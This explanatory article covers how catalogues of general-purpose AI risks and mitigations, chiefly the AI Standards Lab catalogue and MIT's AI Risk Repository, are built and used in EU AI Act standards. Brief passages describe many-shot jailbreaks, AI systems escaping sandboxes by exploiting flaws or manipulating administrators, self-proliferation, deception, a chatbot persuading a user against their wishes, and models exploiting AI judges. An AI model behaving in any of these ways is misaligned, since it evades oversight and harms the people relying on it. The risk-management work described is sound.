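# Catalogues of risks and risk-management measures for general-purpose AI, and their use across technical standards

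## What a risk catalogue is and why standards writers want one

A risk catalogue for general-purpose AI lists ways that models like those behind ChatGPT can lead to harm, measures developers can take in response, or both. Researchers at MIT, a research group called the AI Standards Lab, and the software-security foundation OWASP have each published one. Developers can use a catalogue to check that they have not overlooked anything. Standards committees can use it too, and may copy entries into their own documents.

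The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires the provider of a high-risk system (one that screens job applicants, say, or helps to run critical infrastructure) to reduce its risks until what remains is acceptable, judged in the light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act leaves the technical content of that phrase to standards, so those committees have to write down which risks a competent developer ought to know about. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, suggest that a standard could do this with checklists of specific risks and hazards. Koen Holtman has a stake in the suggestion, since he belongs to the AI Standards Lab and co-wrote its catalogue. But older advice also implies a need for such lists, because whoever assesses a product's risks needs one to start from. Under ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the guide for drafters of standards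 better known as Guide 51, a committee has to decide whether to assess the risks itself, for specific and known hazards, or leave the assessment to readers of the standard, for hazards that they identify.

The material for a catalogue of general-purpose AI risks is spread across research papers, documents that AI companies publish about their own models, and reports of things that went wrong. When the MIT researchers began their catalogue, they retrieved more than 17,000 records and identified 43 existing classifications of AI risk. Peter Slattery, who led the project, told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that he worried decision-makers may "unwittingly consult incomplete overviews" and end up with the same blind spots. By March 2026 the catalogue held 1,725 risks from 74 sources. Collecting risks is only part of the work. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point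 out in *The AI risk repository* that people who write about AI risk use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

Several committees need this material at once. The European Commission has asked for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and the same risk can matter in more than one of them. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore calls for close coordination between the groups drafting them. Coordination with outsiders is harder because the experts are not allowed to reveal what is in a working draft, and they are volunteers, whom the standards organisations do not pay. A list that anyone can download reduces some of these difficulties, since two committees can take the same entry from it without seeing each other's drafts.

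### Harm, risk, risk source and measure

The AI Standards Lab chose the terms in its catalogue to stay close to the AI Act. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that contains the catalogue, defines *harm* as a negative event or social development that causes damage or loss to people, property or the environment. *Risk* is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A *risk source* is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or with others. A *risk-management measure* is anything designed to lower risk, including finding, preventing or reducing a risk source.

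Suppose a company trains a chatbot on web pages that contain private people's home addresses. The addresses in the training data are a risk source. If the chatbot gives one of them to a stalker, the harm is whatever the victim then suffers, and the risk depends on how likely and how severe that harm is. Deleting addresses before training and filtering the chatbot's answers are both risk-management measures. Some risk, called the *residual risk*, will remain after both because the filter will miss some phrasings. The filter's weakness can have its own entry in the catalogue, since Gipiškis and colleagues count the inadequacies of measures as risk sources.

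The word "combination" in the definition of risk does not require multiplying two numbers. The ISO/IEC guide, which defines risk in almost the same words, splits the probability of harm into three parts that a drafter can consider separately: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide defines *hazard* as a potential source of harm, which is close to "risk source". However, harm in the guide means damage to health, property or the environment, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Some AI documents outside product safety define risk entirely differently.

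### Why no list for a general-purpose model is complete

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Large language models are the best-known kind. In Britain and the United States, people more often say "foundation model" or "frontier model". A general-purpose AI *system* is a product with such a model inside it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the model GPT-4.

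Finding hazards usually starts from how people use a product. A drafter following Guide 51 identifies the likely users, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal. This is fairly quick for a kettle, but it is hard to see where the list of uses and misuses would end for a general-purpose model. One model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about medicines, and its developer may never learn of all the products that contain it.

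Pouget and colleagues make a related comparison with food safety. Experts can state how many parts per million of lead are acceptable in a given food, and non-experts can then apply the number. They doubt that the committees working on high-risk AI systems will produce anything similar, because the systems are too diverse and nobody has decades of experience with them. A general-purpose model is presumably an even harder case, because it can be part of many of those systems.

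The legal category of *systemic risk* also changes over time. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions as amended, defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has significant effects on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. This threshold rises with every new generation of models, so a list of systemic risks that was thorough for one year's models may omit risks that come from the next year's capabilities.

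Lists of measures have the same problem. The Joint Research Centre thinks that standards may be unable to list every technique even for robustness (keeping a system working properly despite errors and faults), and would prefer them to set criteria for choosing among techniques. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their catalogue is not exhaustive and that nobody should assume a document derived from it is. They offer a checklist that makes a developer much less likely to overlook a risk, which is a more modest aim than completeness and probably the right one.

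### Catalogues, taxonomies, incident databases and frameworks

These four things often appear together, sometimes on one website, but they serve different purposes. A catalogue consists of descriptions. Each entry in the AI Standards Lab's catalogue explains what a risk source or measure is but leaves open when a developer should act on it.

A taxonomy is a scheme of categories for sorting such entries. The MIT project has a catalogue, which is its database, and two taxonomies. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the Domain Taxonomy sorts the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, including "false or misleading information". The other taxonomy sorts the same entries by how, when and why the risk occurs. Because one catalogue can be sorted in several ways, a committee that dislikes the categories can still use the entries.

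An incident database records events that have happened. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, for example, gathers them from news reports. Such records are good evidence that a risk is real, but they omit harms that have not yet occurred or that no one noticed.

A risk-management framework describes how an organisation should manage risk, from assigning responsibility to reviewing the results. ISO 31000, for example, is an international standard that gives principles and guidelines for managing any kind of risk. A company could follow it conscientiously and still miss a risk that none of its staff had heard of. A catalogue can help by listing such risks, but it does not include a procedure for deciding how much risk to accept.

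### Standards and the bodies that write them

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standards body adopts for repeated or continuous application. A *harmonised standard* is one that a European standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request to help people apply an EU law.

Companies still have a strong reason to follow a harmonised standard. Once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product complying with it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this *presumption of conformity* as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that thinks the product breaks the law has to show it.

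Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, makes the presumption of conformity depend on publication of a standard's reference in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286, on quality management, as the first harmonised standard for the Act. The two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026. On 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) already credited it with providing the presumption, although the tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's entry into force, after publication in the Official Journal, to 14 October.

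Article 40 extends the same benefit to providers of general-purpose models, but so far they have no standards to follow. The Commission had not yet requested any for these models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

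The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests harmonised standards and assesses the finished texts. Its officials attend drafting meetings only as observers. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations (the third is ETSI), write the standards and are independent of the EU institutions. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21.

ISO and IEC write international standards and have a joint subcommittee for AI, SC 42. Both are federations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. In the European system, the national bodies collect comments on drafts from companies, government and civil society, nominate the experts who write the drafts, and vote. Under the 2012 regulation, as the EU amended it in 2022, only their representatives may decide whether to accept a request from the Commission and whether to adopt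 the resulting standard. Since DIN and BSI take part in both the European and the international organisations, the same national body may have to consider two drafts with different answers to the same question about AI risk.

### Three levels of interoperability

Standards on AI risk are interoperable when people can use documents from different standards bodies together. There are three ways to achieve this, and they require different amounts of agreement.

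The most demanding way to align standards is for two bodies to publish the same text. In March 2026 DIN (2026) issued the draft of the European quality-management standard in German and English as DIN EN 18286, and BSI later published the finished version as BS EN 18286:2026. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO likewise allows CEN to adopt an international standard in full. Two committees can do the same on a small scale by pasting the same paragraph from a catalogue entry into their drafts, if its licence allows it.

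Standards bodies can also write their own texts but define the important terms the same way. ISO produced a guide to risk-management terms for this purpose, which it has since replaced with a newer vocabulary. BSI's *Risk management vocabulary* lists the developers of national and sector-specific standards and codes of practice among its intended users. If two committees use the same vocabulary, readers can tell when they mean the same risk, even if they describe it differently.

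When two documents differ in both text and meaning, a *crosswalk*, usually a table, can still show which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, needs one in Europe. According to the European Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new European standard instead of adopting the international one. Many companies had already built their procedures around ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) refers them to a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing management system. Such a mapping shows a company where to look in the other document, but someone still has to read both passages to determine whether they demand the same thing.

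## How the AI Standards Lab catalogue is written, entry by entry

The AI Standards Lab began in March 2023 as a pilot led by Koen Holtman at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out AI safety projects. The following winter, the Lab advertised for two or three analysts to turn AI safety research into contributions to JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. The Lab called these contributions "risk checklists" and planned for them to cover risk sources, harms and risk-management measures. It also hoped to convert parts of a risk-management profile from Berkeley.

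JTC 21 had a use for such text because the proposal for its risk-management standard, which appears in BSI's *NWIP AI Risk Management*, includes checklists of AI-specific risk sources, harms and countermeasures. The checklists were meant as an informational, non-exhaustive overview of the state of the art. Outsiders could not read the committee's drafts, so they had no model to follow. Holtman, who took part in the committee's work for the Netherlands, wrote a style guide for newcomers. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), committee members could share the guide freely with outside experts. A researcher who had never attended a meeting could then write an entry in the right form and give it to a member to submit.

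Gipiškis and colleagues published the catalogue in October 2024 and revised it that November. They wrote it for standards experts, regulators, researchers and safety engineers. It uses AI Act terminology, but they tried to keep it neutral between regulatory frameworks. The Lab seems not to have published a second edition, so the entries still describe the field as it stood in late 2024. Four of the six authors, including Holtman, later worked with Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues on a separate paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

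### The parts of an entry

Every entry has a title, a description and a type, which is either "risk source" or "risk management measure". The description usually runs to a paragraph or two, often with an example, and numbers in brackets cite the research behind it.

A typical entry is titled "Hardware limitations on data center network connections" and has the type "risk management measure". The description starts with the purpose, which is to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The description then explains the mechanism, in which the developer builds the data centre's connections so that data can leave only slowly. Staff can still copy the weights for a backup, but a theft would take long enough for them to notice and stop it. For example, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven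 days to leave over a link that carries one megabyte per second. The description ends by stating that the limit works only if it applies to every outgoing connection from every place that holds the weights.

This entry contains no instruction for developers to install such a limit. Gipiškis and colleagues left that out because they wanted to separate "what is it?" from "when to use it?". They accept that a regulation needs to cover both questions, but their catalogue covers only the first, in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook.

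Separating the description of a measure from the conditions for using it makes sense because the right time to use a measure varies between developers. Slowing connections to prevent theft of a model's weights, for example, would be pointless for a company that publishes them. The catalogue notes that one small company might tightly control who uses its model, while another might publish everything but restrict the model's dangerous capabilities. It adds that some measures, such as hiring outside experts, may cost a small company more than the reduction in risk is worth if its model poses no systemic risk. The separation also helps standards committees, because two committees that disagree about when developers should use a measure can still copy the same description and add their own conditions.

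The catalogue does not always follow its own rule. In an entry on backup systems, an aircraft with AI in its landing gear "must" also have a mechanical or hydraulic way to lower the gear. An entry on energy use includes a sentence about what developers "should" consider. A committee would have to reword these entries before pasting them into an informative annex, which contains no requirements.

Each entry is also supposed to make sense on its own, since a committee may copy one without the others. This leads to some repetition. The catalogue has three explanations of "emergent" abilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones, and two entries on deception contain almost the same sentence about AI systems with an inaccurate model of the world. Occasionally an entry does depend on another. One on giving testers access to the final version of a model refers to "non-decomissionability"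 risk without defining it. A later chapter explains that once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it.

### What the label "Experimental" means

Some measures have the word "Experimental" after their type because not every technique in a research paper belongs to the state of the art that the AI Act refers to. The catalogue follows the European Commission's request for AI standards, which defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology". This does not necessarily include the latest research.

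Gipiškis and colleagues apply this definition differently to risks and to measures. They believe that knowledge of every risk source in the catalogue should count as part of the state of the art, but they want more evidence before counting a measure. Measures labelled "Experimental" often have a demonstrated effect, but the researchers who developed them typically warn that the drawbacks are still poorly understood or that the method is still at the research stage.

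As a result, a developer may be expected to know about a risk for which the catalogue has no mature measure. One example is self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, perhaps after earning or stealing the money to pay for them. The only measure listed with it is an experimental test of whether a system can do this. The expectation still makes sense, because a developer who cannot reduce a known risk can decide not to release the model.

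On a poster about the catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues define a measure as something that reduces risk when used in its proper context. In the paper, they require only that a measure be *designed* to reduce risk. The paper's wording fits the catalogue better, since some of the experimental techniques may not work.

The absence of the label is weaker evidence than its presence. One unlabelled measure, a dashboard that would show users how a model represents them and which strategies it is using, seems at least as experimental as some of the labelled techniques. A committee would be wise to check the research behind an unlabelled entry before presenting it as good practice.

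### The seven chapters

The catalogue fills seven chapters of the paper. The paper gives no totals, but the catalogue contains 109 risk sources and 83 measures if each entry is counted once, by the type printed before its title.

| Chapter | Risk sources | Measures | Measures marked "Experimental" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | 16 | 11 | 3 |
| Model evaluations | 26 | 27 | 6 |
| Attacks and failure modes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
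| Agency | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Deployment | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Impacts of AI | 38 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 109 | 83 | 15 |

One entry appears to be mislabelled. The deployment chapter labels "Release strategy disagreement between developers" as a measure, but the entry describes how one company can undo the caution of others by releasing an equally capable model without restrictions, which is a risk source. Correcting the label would make the totals 110 and 82.

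The numbers are a poor guide to which risks matter most, because the entries vary greatly in scope. Six risk sources concern ways that test material can leak into a model's training data, while a single entry covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The authors do not claim that the risks are equally likely or equally severe.

**Model development** covers data, training and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular job. One risk source is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. A company might fine-tune a chatbot on ordinary customer-service conversations and find that it has become more likely to produce harmful answers. One measure is to restrict a model's web access during training, for example by letting it read pages but blocking the requests and forms through which it could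 send anything out.

The **evaluations** chapter is about finding out what a model can do and whether it is safe. Many of its entries concern benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers may get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This is harder to detect when the training data contains a translation of the test, because a search for the original English questions will not find a French version. One measure is for test creators to add a unique string of characters, known as a canary string, to their documents. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove whatever contains it.

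The chapter on **attacks and failure modes** has no measures, although some measures in other chapters apply to its risks. Many of its entries are about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer tried to prevent. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the harmful answers they want. A few examples may have no effect, but a large number makes a harmful response more likely. The risk therefore grows as developers build models that accept longer prompts.

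**Agency** is about AI systems that pursue objectives by acting on their surroundings. The entry on *goal misgeneralisation* gives the example of a scheduling chatbot whose user always met people in restaurants before the Covid-19 pandemic. When the user asks for an online meeting during the pandemic, the chatbot tries to persuade them that the restaurant is safe. It has learned to schedule meetings in restaurants instead of wherever the user prefers. The chatbot is still good at scheduling and persuasion, so a test of those skills could miss the problem.

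Eleven of the 26 measures in the deployment chapter are techniques or practices for assessing risk, and many of the techniques come from other industries. One is bow-tie analysis, in which a risk assessor draws a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, for example a model telling someone how to make a biological weapon. Causes, such as dangerous material in the training data, go on the left with measures that make the event less likely, such as filtering that material out. Effects go on the right with measures that could limit the damage. The catalogue's examples of these measures include checking customers' identities and censoring the model's outputs.

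The entry on slow network connections is in the cybersecurity chapter. Another entry there describes an AI system escaping from a sandbox, the isolated environment in which a developer trains or tests it. The system might exploit a flaw in the software or hardware, or manipulate the people who administer the sandbox. The chapter also lists sandboxing as a measure.

**Impacts of AI** is the longest list of risk sources, and ranges from electricity use to deepfakes. One financial entry concerns firms that rely on similar models. If the models react to the same market signal in the same way, many firms may sell at once and cause a sudden crash. Parts of the catalogue can go out of date quickly. According to the entry on weapons, for example, current systems do not significantly help someone trying to make a weapon, though they show early signs of doing so. That assessment was based on 2024 models,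 so a committee copying the entry now would have to check it again.

### Measures that create new risk sources

In the catalogue, weaknesses in risk-management measures count as risk sources, so some entries form chains in which a developer who deals with one risk then has to consider another.

One chain starts with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to fool a model. For instance, a sticker on a stop sign might cause a self-driving car to read the sign as an instruction to accelerate. The next entry is a measure, *adversarial training*, in which the developer generates such inputs and trains the model to respond to them correctly.

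The next entry is a risk source, *robust overfitting*. Past some point in adversarial training, further training may make the model worse at resisting attacks it has not seen. This happens particularly after the developer lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Researchers have found the problem with many datasets and training methods. A developer who relied on adversarial training without testing the model on new attacks might think it was getting safer when it was becoming more vulnerable. The catalogue has no specific measure against robust overfitting, so the chain of entries ends here.

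The other chain involves *robustness certificates*, which the authors label "Experimental". A certificate is a guarantee, backed by a mathematical proof, that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. For an image *x* and a model *f*, a certificate with radius *r* guarantees that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the change, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5, and so does changing a hundred values by 0.05 each. If *r* is 0.5, the certificate covers both changes.

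Gipiškis and colleagues point out that such methods cover only certain kinds of change to pixels, up to a limited radius. A sticker on a stop sign can change many pixels by a large amount, so it could easily fall outside the guarantee. The certificate also creates a new risk source. If attackers know the radius, for example because a company published it to reassure customers, they can skip changes within it and concentrate on those just beyond it, which makes a successful attack easier to find.

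The entries on AI judges have a similar structure. When people cannot easily judge a model's answers, a developer can use an AI model to judge them, which is another experimental measure. But AI judges may give higher marks to longer answers or to text they wrote themselves. If the developer trains a new model on those marks, that model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

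The entries have no identifying numbers, and no formal links connect a measure to the risks it reduces or creates. The connection is clear in the chain about adversarial examples because those entries are consecutive, but the measures that might help against jailbreaks are in different chapters from the jailbreaks. This is a disadvantage of writing entries to stand alone, and a committee that copies a measure should also search the catalogue for that measure's known weaknesses.

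### Categories as a search aid

Gipiškis and colleagues sorted the entries into seven chapters by theme to help readers find things. They do not regard the chapters as a taxonomy, and they acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a developer may evaluate a model both during development and after release, so entries on evaluation could go in several places. The catalogue covers the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear under bias in the impacts chapter, where some readers would not look for it.

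The AI Standards Lab catalogue proposes a taxonomy in an appendix, meant to classify causes and harms separately. This is partly a response to MIT's Domain Taxonomy, which includes the domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The catalogue argues that this domain could equally well be a cause of harm.

The scheme for harms has two main branches. *Direct harms* come from an AI system's outputs or actions, and include cyberattacks, hateful content, fraud and loss of privacy. *Negative externalities* include harms from making and running AI hardware, such as environmental damage, and wider effects such as inequality between those who have the best AI and everyone else. The scheme does not fully separate harms from their causes, since the label "Running AI hardware" describes an activity.

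For risk sources, they propose five questions that someone could ask about each entry:

- Was the action that led to the risk intentional, unintentional or partly intentional?
- Did a human, an AI or both together trigger it?
- Did one thing fail, or did the harm come from the interaction of several parts?
- Does the risk come from something the AI can do, or from something it does badly?
- Does the risk emerge before or after deployment?

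The question about interaction is probably the least obvious. In the Flash Crash of 2010, several trading algorithms contributed to a brief stock market collapse although each was working as intended, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the danger. Other answers can lead directly to measures. For instance, identity checks may help with intentional misuse, and human oversight is useful when an AI system could cause harm by itself.

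The authors intended the possible answers to each question to be mutually exclusive but concede that some cases are unclear. When a chatbot invents a false story, for example, one could call the behaviour an ability to write fiction or a failure to tell the truth. They conclude that there is no obvious best way to organise a long list of risk sources and that completeness matters more.

### How the catalogue differs from other lists

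Several ISO/IEC standards already list risk sources or measures, including ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 on information security. Gipiškis and colleagues mostly chose not to describe measures that these standards already cover, which is probably one reason their cybersecurity chapter has only nine entries. A company that used the catalogue as its only checklist could therefore miss basic security measures.

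Like the catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, includes both risks and measures. It describes the tactics and techniques of people who attack AI systems, and ways to stop them. It covers only security, so it cannot replace entries about unreliable benchmarks or users who trust a chatbot too much.

The authors consider the MIT repository the work most similar to their own. MIT's "risks" are similar to their "risk sources". The two main differences they name are that their catalogue also includes measures and that they placed its text in the public domain so that standards writers can paste it into their drafts. The difference in content has narrowed since 2024, because the MIT group has also reviewed 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 that propose frameworks or lists of measures against AI risks.

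## How larger lists are extracted from published documents

The AI Standards Lab wrote its own descriptions of risks and measures. Other researchers build catalogues by collecting documents that already list them, copying out every item and sorting the results. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues first released in August 2024, is the main example for risks. Some of the same researchers later made a smaller database of measures.

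### Finding the documents

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that propose a classification of AI risks, since each one supplies many risks at once. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for works in English that contained a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They kept only documents that proposed their own classification and covered more than one industry. They excluded documents about a single kind of risk, such as unfair decisions, or a single AI tool. They had registered their plan in advance but added the single-risk exclusion afterwards.

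The search returned thousands of records, so two researchers used a program called ASReview to decide which to read first. They labelled a random sample as relevant or irrelevant, and the program used those labels to rank the remaining records by likely relevance. The researchers planned to stop only when they had met four conditions, including that the last 50 records were all irrelevant and that four papers they already knew to be important had all come up.

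The team met the first of these conditions but not the second. One of the four papers was still several thousand places down the list, which they attributed to a bug. They switched to a different model, and the paper appeared within the first two records. If they had relied only on a run of 50 irrelevant records, they would have missed a paper they considered essential.

The team then checked the references of the chosen documents, looked for later works that cited them, and asked experts what was missing. The first release contained 777 risks from 43 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes three later versions. The most recent, from December 2025, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including the AI Standards Lab catalogue. The team still accepts suggestions. It received 78 between March and December 2025 and included nine of them.

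### Copying out the risks and sorting them

Five researchers copied the risks into a spreadsheet. For each risk, they recorded its name and description in the source, the page number, and the document's title, authors and year. They tried to keep the original wording and to avoid interpreting it. Each worked alone, but they met regularly to discuss difficult cases. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract the risks from each document would have reduced the risk of error.

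The MIT team sorted the risks using *best-fit framework synthesis*. In this method, researchers try to sort their material with an existing classification, change the categories where something does not fit, and repeat this until the categories work. The team needed two classifications because some of its sources had sorted risks by cause, such as humans creating dangerous AI by mistake, and others had sorted them by hazard or harm.

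The **Causal Taxonomy** started from a 2016 classification by Roman Yampolskiy, which the team revised over three rounds. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these categories includes an "Other" option for risks that are ambiguous or fit more than one answer. In the current version, 42% of the risks come from decisions or actions of AI systems and 38% from those of humans, while 62% occur after deployment and 13% before it. These percentages describe how the sources present the risks, not estimates of what causes harm in practice.

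The **Domain Taxonomy** started from a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. That classification had six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses. Many of the MIT team's risks did not fit, especially those about security attacks, competition between developers, and failures of AI systems. The team widened some of the areas and added a seventh, for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

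The domains overlap, but a researcher assigns each risk to the one that seems most relevant. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors. So far, 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%) have been classified in this taxonomy, so a search of the database by domain will miss the other 219.

### One risk from sentence to category

One source warns that the "software development toolchain of LLMs is complex and could bring threats" to the finished model. The toolchain is the set of programs that developers use to build large language models (LLMs). Under the MIT procedure, a researcher copies the quoted sentence into a row of the database, with the document's details and the page number.

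Researchers also assign the causal categories. Slattery and colleagues classify the cause of this risk as "Other" because the sentence implies that either humans or AI could exploit the toolchain. Their rules point to "Other" for intent as well, since the sentence doesn't mention anyone's purpose. Timing is harder to decide because a flaw in the tools enters the model before deployment, but an attacker might exploit it only afterwards. One researcher could reasonably choose "pre-deployment" and another "Other".

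The domain is easier to identify, because subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", explicitly includes weaknesses in software development toolchains. A committee working on cybersecurity can select this subdomain, find the sentence and trace it to its original page. The committee would then have to read the source to learn what the threats are.

### The companion database of measures

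Alexander Saeri, one of the creators of the risk repository, led MIT's companion study, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, published in July 2025 and revised that December. The study defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Its database contains actions that people have proposed for reducing risk, but Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether they work, so some may not meet this definition.

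They chose the documents less systematically than the risk team had. They started with ones they already knew, followed up references, looked for works by prominent authors and organisations, and screened the results informally. This gave them 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. These documents include a profile for generative AI from the American standards agency NIST, a British government paper on safety processes for frontier AI, the third draft of the EU Code of Practice, and the AI Standards Lab catalogue.

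The researchers gave each measure an identifier, a name and a description. They had planned to use AI models for much of the extraction, but MIT reported in the July version that the models sometimes missed measures, combined several into one, or added measures that were not in the document. The team had to check the whole database by hand against the sources. AI models were more useful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion. The models, which included Claude 4 Opus and o3, date from 2025, so this is poor evidence of how well current models would do.

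The team extracted 831 measures. To find categories for them, the researchers began with four documents and tried several ways of sorting:

- by stage of risk management, such as identifying or assessing a risk;
- by stage in the life of an AI system, from design to use;
- by who carries out the measure, enforces it or feels its effects;
- by the risk that the measure addresses;
- by whether it changes the technology or people's behaviour.

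A combination of the second and the last fit the most measures. The team revised this scheme three times, testing it on a new document each time, and ended up with four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
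| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% | – |

A committee that starts from a particular risk would probably have preferred the fourth option, sorting by risk. But four of the 13 documents do not say which risks their measures address, so the researchers would often have had to guess. They describe matching measures to risks as a critical next step.

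Of the measures, 815 (98%) fit into the scheme. The share is high partly because the team adjusted the categories to fit the measures and some categories are very broad. The "Risk management" subcategory, for example, includes both a technique for analysing how a complex system could fail and the checks an organisation makes before buying a generative AI product. The team thinks this subcategory needs splitting.

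The 16 measures that did not fit come from eight documents. Some describe conditions in a company more than actions, such as a safety-first culture. Others are general good management, such as building infrastructure that can grow, or concern communication with outsiders, such as avoiding hype and testifying to policymakers. The one measure from the AI Standards Lab catalogue is to train a model so that adapting it for malicious purposes becomes too expensive. It is unclear why this one was left over, since another researcher might well have put it under "Model safety engineering", which covers technical methods that protect a model against exploitation.

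### Where judgement enters

Researchers who extract lists from published documents have to decide what counts as one item. Saeri and colleagues extracted 203 measures from the NIST profile and only 16 from the draft Code of Practice. These counts are a poor measure of how much each document recommends, because a document can present a broad commitment as a single measure or divide it into a dozen steps, and researchers can keep that division or change it.

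Naming the measures is another difficulty. The team used the name in the source if there was one and otherwise made one up. Keeping the original name makes a measure easier to trace, but documents can use the same name for different things. "Red teaming", for example, usually means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, but the documents disagree about who should do this and how. A standardised name would make the entries easier to compare, but might hide that disagreement.

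Neither project removes all the repetition between its sources. The study describes its 831 measures as "distinct", but the totals for the 13 documents add up to exactly 831, so two documents that recommend the same audit presumably produce two rows. The risk repository includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, that build on one another. Merging duplicates would shorten the databases, but someone would have to decide which descriptions are similar enough, and users could no longer see each source's wording.

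Extraction can also copy mistakes from a source. The MIT team extracted 83 measures from the AI Standards Lab catalogue, which labels 83 entries as measures. One of those entries, on disagreement between developers, is mislabelled, so the team probably copied that mistake.

The definition of a mitigation can change what researchers find. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes using GPT-5-mini to extract responses to AI failures from 9,705 entries about incidents. Under its first instructions, the model counted apologies, plans and condemnations as mitigations. The researchers later told it to count only steps taken because of the incident, which ruled out general policies already in place. A database built with the first instructions would have overstated how much organisations do about AI failures.

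### Extracted and purpose-written lists compared

Extracted lists cover much more than most single documents. According to Slattery and colleagues, the average document in the risk repository covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and even the most comprehensive covers only 20. The entries are also easy to check. The MIT AI Risk Initiative links each risk to quotations and page numbers, so a standards committee member who doubts that a risk is real can see who described it and in what words. Its *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* does much the same for measures, with links to sources and supporting evidence. Anyone may reuse the data with attribution.

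However, an extracted list can include only what is in its sources. All 74 documents are in English, 93% appeared after 2020, and most of the frameworks focus on language models. Only 7% discuss *multi-agent risks*, which arise when several AI systems interact. The repository also deliberately excludes documents about a single industry, so it may lack risks that are well known in medicine, for example. Adding more documents of the same kind would do little to fill these gaps.

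The AI Standards Lab catalogue, by contrast, could use the same terms throughout, explain how a measure works and say when it fails, as it does in the entry on slow network connections. A committee can paste such an entry into a draft with little editing, unlike the sentence about toolchains. But the catalogue's coverage depends on what six people knew about and thought worth including. The MIT team published its search terms and exclusions, so others can at least repeat its search and look for what it missed.

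The two kinds of list are not fully independent, because the MIT researchers used the AI Standards Lab catalogue as a source for both databases. A risk that appears in both the catalogue and the repository may therefore be one group's opinion counted twice. A committee would still benefit from using the MIT databases to look for gaps in its draft and the AI Standards Lab catalogue as a source of text.

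### Why frequent entries are not necessarily important

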